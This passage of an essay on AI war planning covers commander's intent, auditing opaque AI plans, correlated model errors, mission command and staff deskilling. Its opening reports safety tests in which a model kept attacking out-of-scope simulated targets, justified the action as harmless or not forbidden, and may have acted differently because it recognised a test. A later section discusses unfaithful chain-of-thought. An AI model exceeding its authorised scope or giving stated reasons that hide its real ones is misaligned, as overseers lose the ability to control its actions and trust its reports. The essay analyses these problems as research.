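Britain's AI Security Institute found a clearer case in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cyber tests, the model sometimes continued to attack targets after the testers told it that anything not listed was out of bounds, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In its reasoning, the model sometimes identified an action as out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Neither OpenAI nor the institute was testing war plans, but in the cases where the model correctly identified the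 limit, a clearer instruction would not have been enough.

Armed forces can enforce some limits outside the planner. For example, a separate program could block any order whose route crosses a certain border, however the planner justified it. No such program could enforce a limit like "do not make the enemy's leaders believe that we mean to overthrow them".

### Would a superhuman planner infer what leaders want?

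One reply is that a superhuman planner would understand its leaders' wishes better than any staff does. Human staffs misread orders too, and in the Risk study a small trained model recovered players' aims better than people did. A far more capable AI could study a prime minister's speeches, decisions and cabinet papers, and would know without a formula that a wider war is a disaster. The reply is persuasive where the formula leaves something out. Plan A wins only if the planner must follow the formula literally, and a planner free to use its general knowledge would probably question it.

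But an AI cannot infer a decision that leaders have not made. If half the cabinet would trade the province for peace and half would not, the AI could predict how the argument might end, but acting on that prediction would take the decision away from the cabinet. It might also infer intentions that it should not serve. An AI that is very good at inferring intent would notice if a prime minister who publicly fights to protect the province mainly wants to win the next election. An AI that understands a limit may still break it, as the Astra tests suggest.

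A government could test how well an AI infers ministers' intent before relying on it. During peacetime exercises, ministers could choose privately between pairs of plans, some differing mainly in the risk of a wider war or the terms of peace. The AI and the staff would each predict the choices. If the AI predicted better, it would make sense to have it draft the statement of aims for ministers to correct. Before a war, ministers would need to discuss the pairs they disagreed on, because on those they have no shared intent for an AI to infer.

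## Can commanders carry out plans they cannot understand?

Most soldiers carry out orders without seeing the reasoning behind them. A commander must also choose the plan over the alternatives and recognise when it is failing. A commander can still reasonably adopt an AI's plan without following how the AI arrived at it, if people can check the facts and assumptions behind the plan and the early results it should produce. These checks catch many bad plans, but they cannot show that a strange plan is the best one, and they require officers who still know how to plan.

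### Hill and Blair's dilemma

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair argue that the more original an AI's plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand. Officers judge plans by doctrine, historical analogies and clear chains of cause and effect. An AI that has learned its own rules of thumb can depart from all of these, as AlphaGo did with Move 37. Commanders are therefore least able to judge the plans that offer the greatest advantage.

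The AI's explanation of a plan may not help, because it could be plausible but bear little relation to how the AI chose the plan. Hill and Blair compare such explanations to the story of Santa Claus, which satisfies a child but has nothing to do with how the presents arrived. Staffs at war would lack the time to check the explanation, so the commander must either act on a plan that nobody understands or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who accepts such plans. Hill and Blair want commanders to base their trust on results and cross-checks instead of explanations.

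Hill and Blair do not measure the link between originality and obscurity, and research on chess programs gives it mixed support. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers that make it strong. However, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be read out of AlphaZero, although it never saw a human game. Both results concern the inside of a network, and a person may still find a move easy to understand even where human concepts are hard to detect.

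### What Sherman understood

Hill and Blair's main historical example is Grant's Vicksburg campaign, which Sherman expected to fail. But Sherman understood the plan. He objected that the army would march deep into enemy territory without a secure supply line and be trapped there. He disagreed with Grant's forecast, which is a different problem from being unable to tell why a plan should work.

Evidence can help settle this kind of disagreement. After Confederate cavalry burned Grant's depot at Holly Springs in December 1862, his army fed itself from the Mississippi countryside. Grant therefore had some reason to think it could do so again, and Sherman could weigh that reason without sharing Grant's instinct for the campaign.

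Sherman also knew and trusted Grant, as Hill and Blair point out. He had served under Grant at Shiloh the year before, could question him in person, and knew that Grant would suffer from a defeat too. With an AI, a commander has only a track record, which stops applying when the military changes models, as it did when it replaced Claude in Maven.

The Vicksburg campaign was a bold plan that worked. In September 1944 the Polish general Stanisław Sosabowski doubted the Allied plan to seize a chain of bridges as far as Arnhem, and the operation failed. A commander given a plan that seems reckless does not know beforehand whether it will succeed like Vicksburg or fail like Arnhem.

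### Four things to audit

A staff can audit a plan's inputs, its assumptions, its predicted effects and the reasons for choosing it. Suppose a commander with two reserve divisions faces a breakthrough in the north and a threat in the south. The AI's advice, which baffles the staff, is to let the northern line fall back and send both divisions east, where nothing is happening, to cut the road that supplies the northern attackers.

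| What to audit | Question in this case | Can the staff check it without following the AI's reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Are the reports on the road and the enemy's fuel accurate and recent? | Yes, by going back to the original reports or sending scouts |
| Assumptions | Is the southern force a feint? | Largely, by asking specialists and rerunning the plan with the assumption changed |
| Predicted effects | Will the divisions arrive with enough fuel? Will the attackers halt within two days? | The fuel, yes; the enemy's reaction, only as the plan unfolds |
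| Reasons | Why is this better than reinforcing the north? | Only in part, by testing whether the recommendation changes when a stated reason does |

The inputs include the data the AI learned from. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) imagine a system that advises leaders on going to war, in which some of the models learned about enemy movements from data that people collected and labelled in peacetime. A staff that checked only today's reports would miss any problems in that data. Assaad and Williams also warn that an error in one component can spread to the others, so the staff should check what passes between components as well as the initial inputs.

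The staff can often reduce a puzzling plan to a question that officers know how to debate. Suppose the eastern plan has an 80 per cent chance of success if the southern force is a feint and a 20 per cent chance if it is real, while reinforcing the north has a 55 per cent chance either way. The eastern plan is then better only if the chance of a feint is above about 58 per cent. The commander can ask intelligence officers whether they think it is that high, without knowing how the AI found the plan. The staff still has to check the success rates, and the plan may depend on an assumption that nobody listed.

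Predicted effects are the hardest of the first three to check, because they depend on the enemy. Assaad and Williams note that a realistic test of such a system may be impossible until leaders have made the decision and the consequences have followed. A commander can get some of the evidence sooner by having the AI make early predictions in writing. Suppose the commander thinks it is 50 per cent likely that the AI has read the enemy correctly. The attackers are 90 per cent likely to halt within two days if it has, and 30 per cent likely if it has not. If they halt, the commander should raise the probability that the AI is right to 75 per cent. If they keep coming, that probability falls to about 12 per cent, and the commander should turn the divisions round. The plan therefore needs a point at which turning back is still possible.

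### The nuclear war plan of 1960–62

Leaders can lose their grasp of a plan even when humans did all the reasoning behind it. In 1960 a staff under General Thomas Power, who also commanded the U.S. Strategic Air Command, wrote the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the plan, which targeted the Soviet Union, China and their allies, as essentially a massive nuclear strike.

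The staff calculated how many weapons each target needed. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, reports that the historian David Rosenberg found evidence that the planners wanted up to a 97 per cent assurance of destroying the first 200 aim points. If each weapon has a 75 per cent chance of destroying its target, reaching 97 per cent takes three weapons, because two give only 94 per cent assurance and three give 98. The planners' damage estimates also counted blast but left out fire and fallout, which made each weapon look less destructive than it was. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have missed this omission.

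The post's title gives the estimated dead as 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles. The requirement to destroy the aim points did not mention these people. General David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, did not need to follow the damage calculations to see that the plan was bad. An official who attended a 1960 briefing later recalled Shoup objecting that a plan that killed so many Chinese when it might not even be their war was not a good plan.

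President Eisenhower was alarmed by the plan's excess after his science adviser examined it in late 1960, but he left office with it in place. The plan, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961 under President Kennedy. On 20 July, after a briefing on the consequences of nuclear war, Kennedy remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race", according to the National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014). He did not receive his formal briefing on SIOP-62 until 13 September. The briefing text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), calls the plan the "optimum employment" of American atomic forces, but it was optimal only for the goals and damage rules the planners had chosen.

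Six days earlier, General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, had received an outside review of the plan by Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) summarises the review, which examined the plan's approach to targets, its planning factors and its limitations. Kaysen also offered an alternative, a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. His review shows that a capable outsider with access to the documents could question the assumptions of a very large plan. Few such people had access because SIOP-62 was so secret, and leaders who keep an AI's war plans equally secret would also have few outsiders able to question them.

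### Can an AI's stated reasons be trusted?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it names every factor that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how those factors combined.

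The reasoning a model gives often leaves out what influenced its answer. In a common test, researchers plant a cue in a question, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary DeepSeek model. DeepSeek-R1 still left out the influence in about four cases in ten. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary questions without planted cues.

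*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A campaign plan may be complicated enough that a model has to work through it in writing, and that written reasoning might be more reliable than a short justification added to a finished plan. But a military can't easily tell how reliable a particular model's reasoning is, because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

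Hill and Blair are therefore right that an AI's explanation may be a Santa Claus story. But even an invented explanation contains claims a staff can check, such as that a bridge will carry a tank or that an enemy division is short of fuel. The staff can also test whether the stated reason is the real one. If the AI says it recommends going east because of the southern feint, officers can rerun the problem with convincing evidence that the southern force is about to attack. If the AI still recommends going east, the feint was probably not the real reason.

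### Agreement among independent AIs

Hill and Blair propose that a plan reach the commander only if several independently developed AIs agree on it. If the AIs disagree, people investigate why. The idea comes from field artillery, where a battery fires only when separate calculations of the firing data match within a tolerance, then corrects its aim based on where the first rounds land.

If three systems are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Suppose instead that half of each system's errors come from a shared cause, such as a false intelligence report or a mistaken doctrine in the texts they all learned from. The shared cause misleads all three on 5 per cent of problems. Their separate errors almost never coincide, so all three are wrong together about 50 times as often as before.

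This defeats the safeguard only if the wrong answers agree, since three different bad plans would alert the staff. If wrong answers always agree, about one in 17 of the plans that pass the check is wrong, compared with one in 730 if the errors are independent. The AIs also disagree on 14 per cent of problems instead of 27, so the staff investigates less often and may take the agreement as a sign of reliability.

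Assuming that half the errors are shared is not pessimistic for current models. It corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.47, where 0 means the systems err independently and 1 means they always err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, when choosing the better of two chatbot replies. With only two options, models that are wrong on the same question must give the same wrong answer.

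Models often choose the same wrong answer even when there are several to choose from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice would give 33 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds in war planning, agreement among the best AI strategists would be weaker evidence that a plan is sound than agreement among mediocre ones, for the same total number of errors.

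*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) supports relying on consensus, finding that independently trained models picked out correct answers better than one model that answered repeatedly or checked its own work. The models can still all agree on a wrong answer. Liu calculates the chance of this as the chance that all the models err, multiplied by *s* once for each model, where *s* is the chance that a model that errs gives the common wrong answer. If *s* is 80 per cent in the example above, the 5 per cent falls to about 2.6. In Liu's tests, four models unanimously gave the same wrong answer on none of the problems from a mathematics competition, but on 14.3 per cent of general-knowledge questions with up to ten options.

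War planning probably has some of the features of both. The reserve can go north, go south, go east or stay, so AIs that get this broad choice wrong may easily pick the same wrong option. Their detailed plans will never match exactly, and someone must decide which differences matter. Artillery officers can state their tolerance in metres, but a staff has no such unit for comparing campaign plans. Two artillery crews given the same wrong coordinates will also agree with each other and miss. They can discover the mistake from their first rounds with little harm done, whereas a commander may get only one move in a campaign.

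Military staffs could make agreement more informative in several ways:

- They could choose AIs by how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could squeeze two models' answers together, which shows how much structure the answers share. Shared failures were about half as common among the least similar pairs of models as among the most similar. The measure explains only a modest part of the variation, however.
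- They could include weaker models. Hossain and colleagues found that leading and smaller models shared few errors with each other. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent on one set of questions and from 67.3 to 71.3 per cent on another. On the first set, however, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better by themselves, at 93.3 per cent.
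- They could challenge agreed answers with new evidence. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a 2026 study of medical questions, retrieved evidence against the answer overturned 14 to 27 per cent of wrong unanimous answers and only 3 to 6 per cent of right ones. Simply telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746.

Disagreement among models may be more useful than agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. A lone dissenting model is therefore often worth considering. The vote does not identify which model is right, but a person with independent evidence might be able to.

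### Learning from a superhuman player

People can sometimes learn what a superhuman system knows. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the chess program's network for patterns behind its choice of one line of play over another. They kept those that another AI could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

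Each grandmaster first tried to solve chess puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions without any verbal explanation, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from none out of 12 to five. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

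In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's new position exposed the enemy king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The idea surprised a world-class player, but anyone who plays chess can follow it once they see the moves.

The study is small and had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. They also kept only the concepts that another AI could learn, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates, so the grandmasters saw unusually teachable ones. The result shows that some superhuman knowledge can be taught, but gives little indication of how much.

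Hill and Blair consider explaining an AI's plans during a battle, when there is no time for it. Officers could study the plans in peacetime, as the grandmasters did, by predicting the AI's choice in an exercise and then working through how its plan unfolds. The lessons would be less reliable than in chess, because a simulator would have to show that the plan works. But a staff that had studied many of an AI's strange plans would find new ones less strange.

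### When staffs stop planning

Every check described so far needs people who can plan. The officers in the Army War College wargame who followed an AI's unworkable plan discovered the flaw themselves, because they knew how a theatre army moves. If staffs stop planning, later officers may not know enough to notice such flaws.

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) describe the skill at risk as *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for the ability to quickly grasp a confused situation and see the decisive point. They argue that commanders develop it by repeatedly judging for themselves under uncertainty. A commander who habitually accepts an AI's answers gets less practice, even if each answer is good. They also fear that widespread use of similar AIs will reduce the variety of thinking that helps armies notice deception and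 surprise. If so, the correlation problem extends to people, because a reviewer who learned to plan from an AI is likely to share its blind spots.

Their argument is theoretical, but researchers have measured lost skill in other professions. In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the mental work that automation usually does for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and working out the next navigation step. Planning a campaign is closer to these tasks than to hand-flying, because it is almost entirely mental work.

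In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the drop.

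Plans made without AI can also be poorly informed. An article in War Room (2024), the Army War College's online journal, describes six planners who had to work out options for defending NATO's eastern flank before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They had little time and sometimes only a map, and they often relied on a "best guess". The article argues for giving such planners an AI adviser, which one of its authors developed. An instructor who used the adviser in class thought that having students criticise its answers would sharpen their thinking. When the AI listed three main points in one lesson, the instructor knew the material well enough to notice that it had missed two principles.

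Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that commanders write down their reasoning, that academies train officers to contest AI advice, and that headquarters keep a way of working without it. Armed forces could also test whether these steps are enough. Each year a staff would plan one exercise without AI, and outside officers would grade the plan alongside those of earlier years without knowing when each was written. If the grades fell, the commander would have reason to put less weight on that staff's approval of an AI's plan.

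## Would AI direction end mission command?

AI direction would probably reduce the role of mission command but not end it. A headquarters with AI that can monitor a whole theatre has less need to leave decisions to officers on the spot and is more tempted to make them itself. But an enemy can cut the links that carry its orders, and cut-off units have to decide for themselves. AI could help there too, by making planning easy enough for small units to do themselves.

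### Prussian origins and American doctrine

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces mission command to the reforms Prussia made after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. The reformers saw that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought that no plan was certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He issued only essential orders and left tactical details to subordinates. He argued that a commander who kept intervening took on other people's work until he had more than he could do. The German army wrote this approach into its regulations in 1888.

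The U.S. Army gives similar reasons today. War is too chaotic for any plan to cover every possibility. No single person knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with the number of decisions in combat. Officers on the spot often see threats and opportunities first. Communications may also fail, so subordinates who cannot reach their commander must depart from orders that no longer fit.

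The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Disciplined initiative means following the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then acting to achieve the intent and reporting when possible. The Army treats Grant's orders to Sherman in April 1864 as a model. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, but left the method to him. Sherman replied six days later with a plan and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant.

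The Army varies how far it applies mission command. Commanders control a river crossing tightly because many units must act at the right moment, but loosen control in a pursuit. In practice, the Army also falls short of its manual. Robinson (2022), in *Understanding Mission Command*, was persuaded that the Army had missed its goal of having all its leaders understand the idea. An article in War Room attributed the shortfall to low trust and a bureaucratic aversion to risk.

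### How AI draws decisions upwards

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that the Prussians adopted mission command mainly because new technology had increased distances and speeds until one headquarters could no longer direct a battle. If technology made mission command necessary, later technology might make it unnecessary. In the 1990s, some officers were already predicting that digital communications would end it.

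An AI that sees the whole theatre weakens some of the Army's reasons for mission command more than others. It can follow hundreds of units at once, so the number of decisions matters much less. Drones and vehicle sensors can send it much of what only a captain used to see, but they can't detect that the company is close to refusing orders or that a village mayor is lying. It can revise a plan quickly after a surprise, but the enemy still hides and falsifies information. It does nothing about broken communications, which do more harm to a force that waits for instructions from the centre.

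The AI also gives senior commanders a reason to bypass their subordinates. Suppose it finds a gap in the enemy line that one battalion could reach in an hour, but an order passed down through corps, division and brigade would take three hours to arrive. The theatre commander can sensibly send the order straight to the battalion. The brigade commander then loses a battalion that the brigade's plan relied on, and after this happens a few times will learn to wait for instructions.

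*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) warns that battlefield transparency can tempt leaders to micromanage tactical decisions. It proposes that AI condense the data going up the chain of command and send only short, relevant guidance down, since research suggests that more information improves decisions only up to a point. This would protect junior officers from overload, but a general who can see a company's position could still tell the company where to go.

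Even before today's AI, modern mission command tied commanders at different levels closely together so that their decisions aligned. King (2018) found this in *Mission Command 2.0*, which studied the American generals Stanley McChrystal and James Mattis. This closer coordination risks leaving subordinates with only execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* points out that even Russia's rigid system decentralises execution, so an army that delegates nothing else has no mission command. A theatre AI that sent each battalion its routes and timings would leave the battalion's officers with only execution.

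### How AI could push decisions down

A brigade has usually depended on higher headquarters partly because planning takes many trained people. Software such as CADET suggested long ago that a few officers could do much of this work. In July 2026 the U.S. Army announced that a new command system was ready to spread across the force and would let every level from soldier to corps run AI tools (*Army leaders*, 2026). This is the Army's own account, and DefenseScoop reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had warned that gaps in information could hinder the plans.

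In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024), Clint Hinote, a retired U.S. Air Force general, proposes that a commander and staff train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations before a war, then send copies to subordinate headquarters when it starts. A commander's written statement of intent is a paragraph long and often unclear. Hinote expects the algorithms to represent what the commander wants in much more detail, and to keep doing so after a unit loses contact.

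This works only if the software interprets the commander's words as the commander means them. Officers learn to understand one another in this way by studying the same campaigns and solving the same map exercises. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) suggests recording such exercises as data, so that people and machines have a common set of examples.

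### One jammed brigade

Suppose a brigade has orders to seize a road junction by dawn. The theatre plan assumes that an enemy armoured division will use that road to reach the main battle in the north, and the brigade's purpose is to keep the division out of that battle for two days. Soon after the brigade sets off, the enemy jams its radio and satellite links. The brigade's scouts then find the enemy division on a different road to the west, eight hours from a railway bridge that would take it north. The brigade can reach the bridge in four hours, which leaves four hours to decide and write new orders.

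Armies plan for this kind of attack. Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) reports on new U.S. Army guidance in which a commander strikes an enemy command post while jamming its backup communications. The same guidance describes the Army's own communications as "overly reliant on vulnerable space-based links", according to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026).

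**Central AI direction.** The theatre AI sends each battalion its route and timings, and the small brigade staff mostly passes them on. With the link cut, the brigade follows its last orders, takes the junction on time and guards an empty road while the enemy crosses the bridge. If the link had held, this arrangement might have done best. The AI could have redirected the brigade within minutes and sent aircraft and a second brigade to help, provided it acted on the scouts' reports and not on the decoys the enemy had left on the first road.

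**Human mission command.** The brigade commander knows why the junction mattered and can see that it no longer does. A full planning process takes the staff six hours, so the brigade would reach the bridge two hours late. A hurried order that considers only one option takes two hours, which would get the brigade there two hours early with a rougher plan. The commander may be mistaken, since the western column could be a feint, or friendly artillery may have orders to destroy the bridge just as the brigade arrives. The U.S. Army tells subordinates to weigh the benefit of acting against the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation.

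**Local AIs that share the commander's intent.** A copy of the AI on the brigade's own computers drafts the move in minutes. Officers spend an hour checking it, and the brigade arrives with three hours to spare. The copy can only roughly estimate what neighbouring units' copies will do, because those copies do not have the scouts' report and still predict that someone will hold the junction.

The local AIs are copies, so they are more likely than a group of human commanders to all make the same mistake. If tanks never used railway bridges in the simulations, the brigade's copy may mistake the western column for a decoy, and every other copy would do the same. Hinote expects faults of this kind, such as an enemy fooling the software or the software using up scarce weapons too fast. He wants officers "inside the loop", trained to notice when the algorithms depart from the intent and to correct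 them while the fighting continues. He rejects a return to purely human command because it would slow the unit down. His officers would have to understand the intent well enough to overrule software meant to represent it.

| | Link fails, plan still right | Link holds, plan wrong | Link fails, plan wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central AI direction | Follows its last orders until something unexpected happens | Changes course in minutes, if the AI believes the scouts | Holds the wrong junction |
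| Human mission command | Carries on and adapts | Reports, proposes a change and waits for other staffs to adjust | Reaches the bridge with a hurried plan |
| Local AIs | Carries on and adapts quickly | Proposes a change within minutes | Reaches the bridge early, unless every copy shares the mistake |

Whether central AI direction outperforms human mission command depends largely on how often the link fails. Suppose central direction succeeds 80 per cent of the time with a working link and 25 per cent without one, while mission command succeeds 65 and 55 per cent of the time. Central direction is then better as long as the link fails in fewer than one operation in three. But the enemy can make the link fail more often by jamming it. Successful jamming lowers the centrally directed force's chance of success by 55 percentage points and the other force's by only 10, so an enemy has far more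 reason to invest in jamming against central direction.

An army might hope to use central direction while the link works and switch to decentralised command when it fails. Huang and Zhao (2026), in *Decentralized Command and Control in the Littoral Strike Group*, recommend something like this for Taiwan's navy, treating decentralised command as an option for some conditions and not a replacement for central control. But a staff that has only passed on orders for months cannot start planning well in the hour when the jamming begins. Ding (2025), in *The Right Direction*, a Chinese-language essay, reports that decentralised command, the harder of the two, was one emphasis of Taiwan's Han Kuang exercise in July 2025. This raises the question of how middle and junior commanders lead once the command system goes down. Ding writes that some Chinese experts favour opening an attack by destroying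 that system, as they think the United States has done since 1991.

### Does China prefer central control?

Chinese military writers call war that relies heavily on AI "intelligentised". Their texts are more mixed than Western readers often assume when they see in them a plan to direct everything from the top.

An article in PLA Daily (2021), the Chinese military's newspaper, argues that decisions based only on a commander's experience are now too slow. It puts the cycle from observing to acting at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003 and almost no time in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. This is an argument for machine help, which company commanders could use as well as theatre headquarters. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned that human supervision could weaken or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy, and that a misjudgement by an autonomous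 system at the strategic level would be devastating.

RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) found that some researchers in China's People's Liberation Army also advocate mission command, as a way to meet the growing demands of future war. Beijing prefers central political control. If that preference prevails, RAND expects slower and less flexible decisions, and leaders might bypass the chain of command more often with "skip echelon" orders to lower units, according to Military Times (2025). Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who co-wrote the RAND report, told Military Times that the Communist Party will almost certainly keep putting control first, though reformers would reply that it can decentralise execution and still keep control "when it matters".

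The obstacle is partly institutional. T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a U.S. Army report, explains that commanders in the PLA's ground forces share responsibility with political officers from company level up. An Air University article adds that neither may decide alone, and that a party committee can review a decision if one fails to consult the other. The commander and political officer of a jammed Chinese brigade would therefore have to agree before it left the junction.

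Hinote's design might therefore appeal to Beijing more than to Washington. An AI trained at the centre and copied to every brigade would apply the leadership's wishes even in units it cannot reach, without depending on the judgement of officers it does not fully trust. Each brigade would act without orders, which might look like decentralisation, but its officers would have no more freedom than before. There is no public evidence that the PLA plans this. Most analysis of Chinese command is American, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have little evidence of how its units would behave once cut off.

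### Smaller headquarters

American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, by the scholar and reserve officer Benjamin Jensen, argues that military staffs are still organised much as they were in Napoleon's time. Armies have added so many people to handle air, space and information that coordination slows the work, and their large command posts are easy to find and hit. Jensen cites the destruction of static Russian headquarters in Ukraine, in what has been called the "Graveyard of Command Posts". He expects AI agents to take over routine staff work and let fewer officers run several planning groups at once. In the staff design that did best in his team's tests, the agents continuously revise the options as new data arrives.

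The U.S. Army is already breaking up its headquarters so they can survive attack. According to DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum*, a 2026 doctrine note calls the use of large, static command posts against a modern enemy "suicidal". DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, describes the replacement as a spread-out network of smaller nodes.

Richards and Arrington, writing in War on the Rocks in October 2026, support smaller staffs but worry about what armies will cut. They want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, such as the officers who collect data and assemble briefings. They would keep most of the part that coordinates information and answers for it, with experienced officers who can challenge the software. They propose that the Pentagon first test such a staff in one headquarters. If the Pentagon cuts too deeply, they warn, the smaller headquarters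 may be more brittle. It would have no one to replace a section chief lost in a crisis, and officers who never plan by hand may be unable to when the network fails. It would also quickly process any decoys and false signals an enemy fed it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two dangers compare. Suppose the enemy destroys a large headquarters 30 per cent of the time and a small one 5 per cent. The large one has four planners, and the small one has one planner and an AI. Each planner, like the AI, is independently out of action 20 per cent of the time. The large headquarters will then be unable to plan about 30 per cent of the time, and the small one about 9 per cent. If jamming disables the AI completely, the small headquarters' figure rises to 24 per cent, which is still lower. But if its remaining planner is also out of practice and can produce a workable plan only half the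 time, the figure rises to 62 per cent. On these assumptions, the small headquarters is safer under jamming only if its officers keep planning without the AI in peacetime.

### Initiative inside an unexplained plan

The U.S. Army holds that commanders and subordinates need to agree on the outcome more than on how to reach it. By that standard, a brigade commander can show initiative within a plan whose logic nobody can explain. If a theatre AI orders the brigade to hold a junction, the commander needs to know that the purpose is to keep an enemy division out of the north, but not why the AI chose that junction over six others.

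An AI planner may not have a purpose of that kind to pass on. It might send the brigade to the junction because plans that include the move win more simulated campaigns. The move could help in several small ways: it could block the road, threaten a fuel depot and draw enemy aircraft away from the north. A staff officer who writes "block the road" in the order is guessing at the main reason. If the threat to the depot mattered most, a commander who sensibly left the junction when the enemy took another road would damage the plan.

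Human commanders also give orders without reasons, often for secrecy. Troops in a feint may not know that it is one, so they can do little but follow their instructions closely. An army can command a few units this way, but it would lose most of the benefit of mission command if it did so with every unit.

Planners could reduce the problem by stating each task's purpose and the condition that would end the task, such as "hold the junction until the enemy division has passed by another route". Before the operation, the staff could test the stated purpose by rerunning the plan with that condition met, and correct it if necessary while the link still worked.

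Trust is harder to provide. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* argues that black-box systems give subordinates little basis for initiative. Records of the AI's ratings could make this worse. After a failure, an officer who followed a plan that the software gave a 70 per cent chance of success can point to the rating, while one who departed from it has to explain why. The U.S. Army expects commanders to accept honest mistakes in training so that subordinates learn to act, and they would have to do the same for officers who wrongly overrule the AI.

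Armies can test whether officers still act on their own by cutting communications during exercises. The organisers could plant an error in the central plan in some exercises and leave it sound in others. They would then count how many brigade commanders rightly depart from the flawed plan and how many wrongly depart from the sound one. Repeating this every few years, as staffs come to rely more on AI, would reveal any decline in initiative before a war.

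## Who gains power when an AI does the planning?

In most states, civilian leaders have the authority to order a war but depend on generals for the expertise to plan it, while generals depend on leaders for permission, money and aims. *Armed Servants* (2003), by the American political scientist Peter Feaver, treats this as a problem of supervision, in which leaders employ experts whose work they cannot fully judge and must decide how closely to watch them.

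An AI strategist would give expertise to whoever controls it, whether political leaders, generals or the company that trained it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 suggests that a government with other suppliers can prevail over a vendor. Legislatures and the public would probably lose the most power, because they would see the least of how the system is used.

### Moltke's trains

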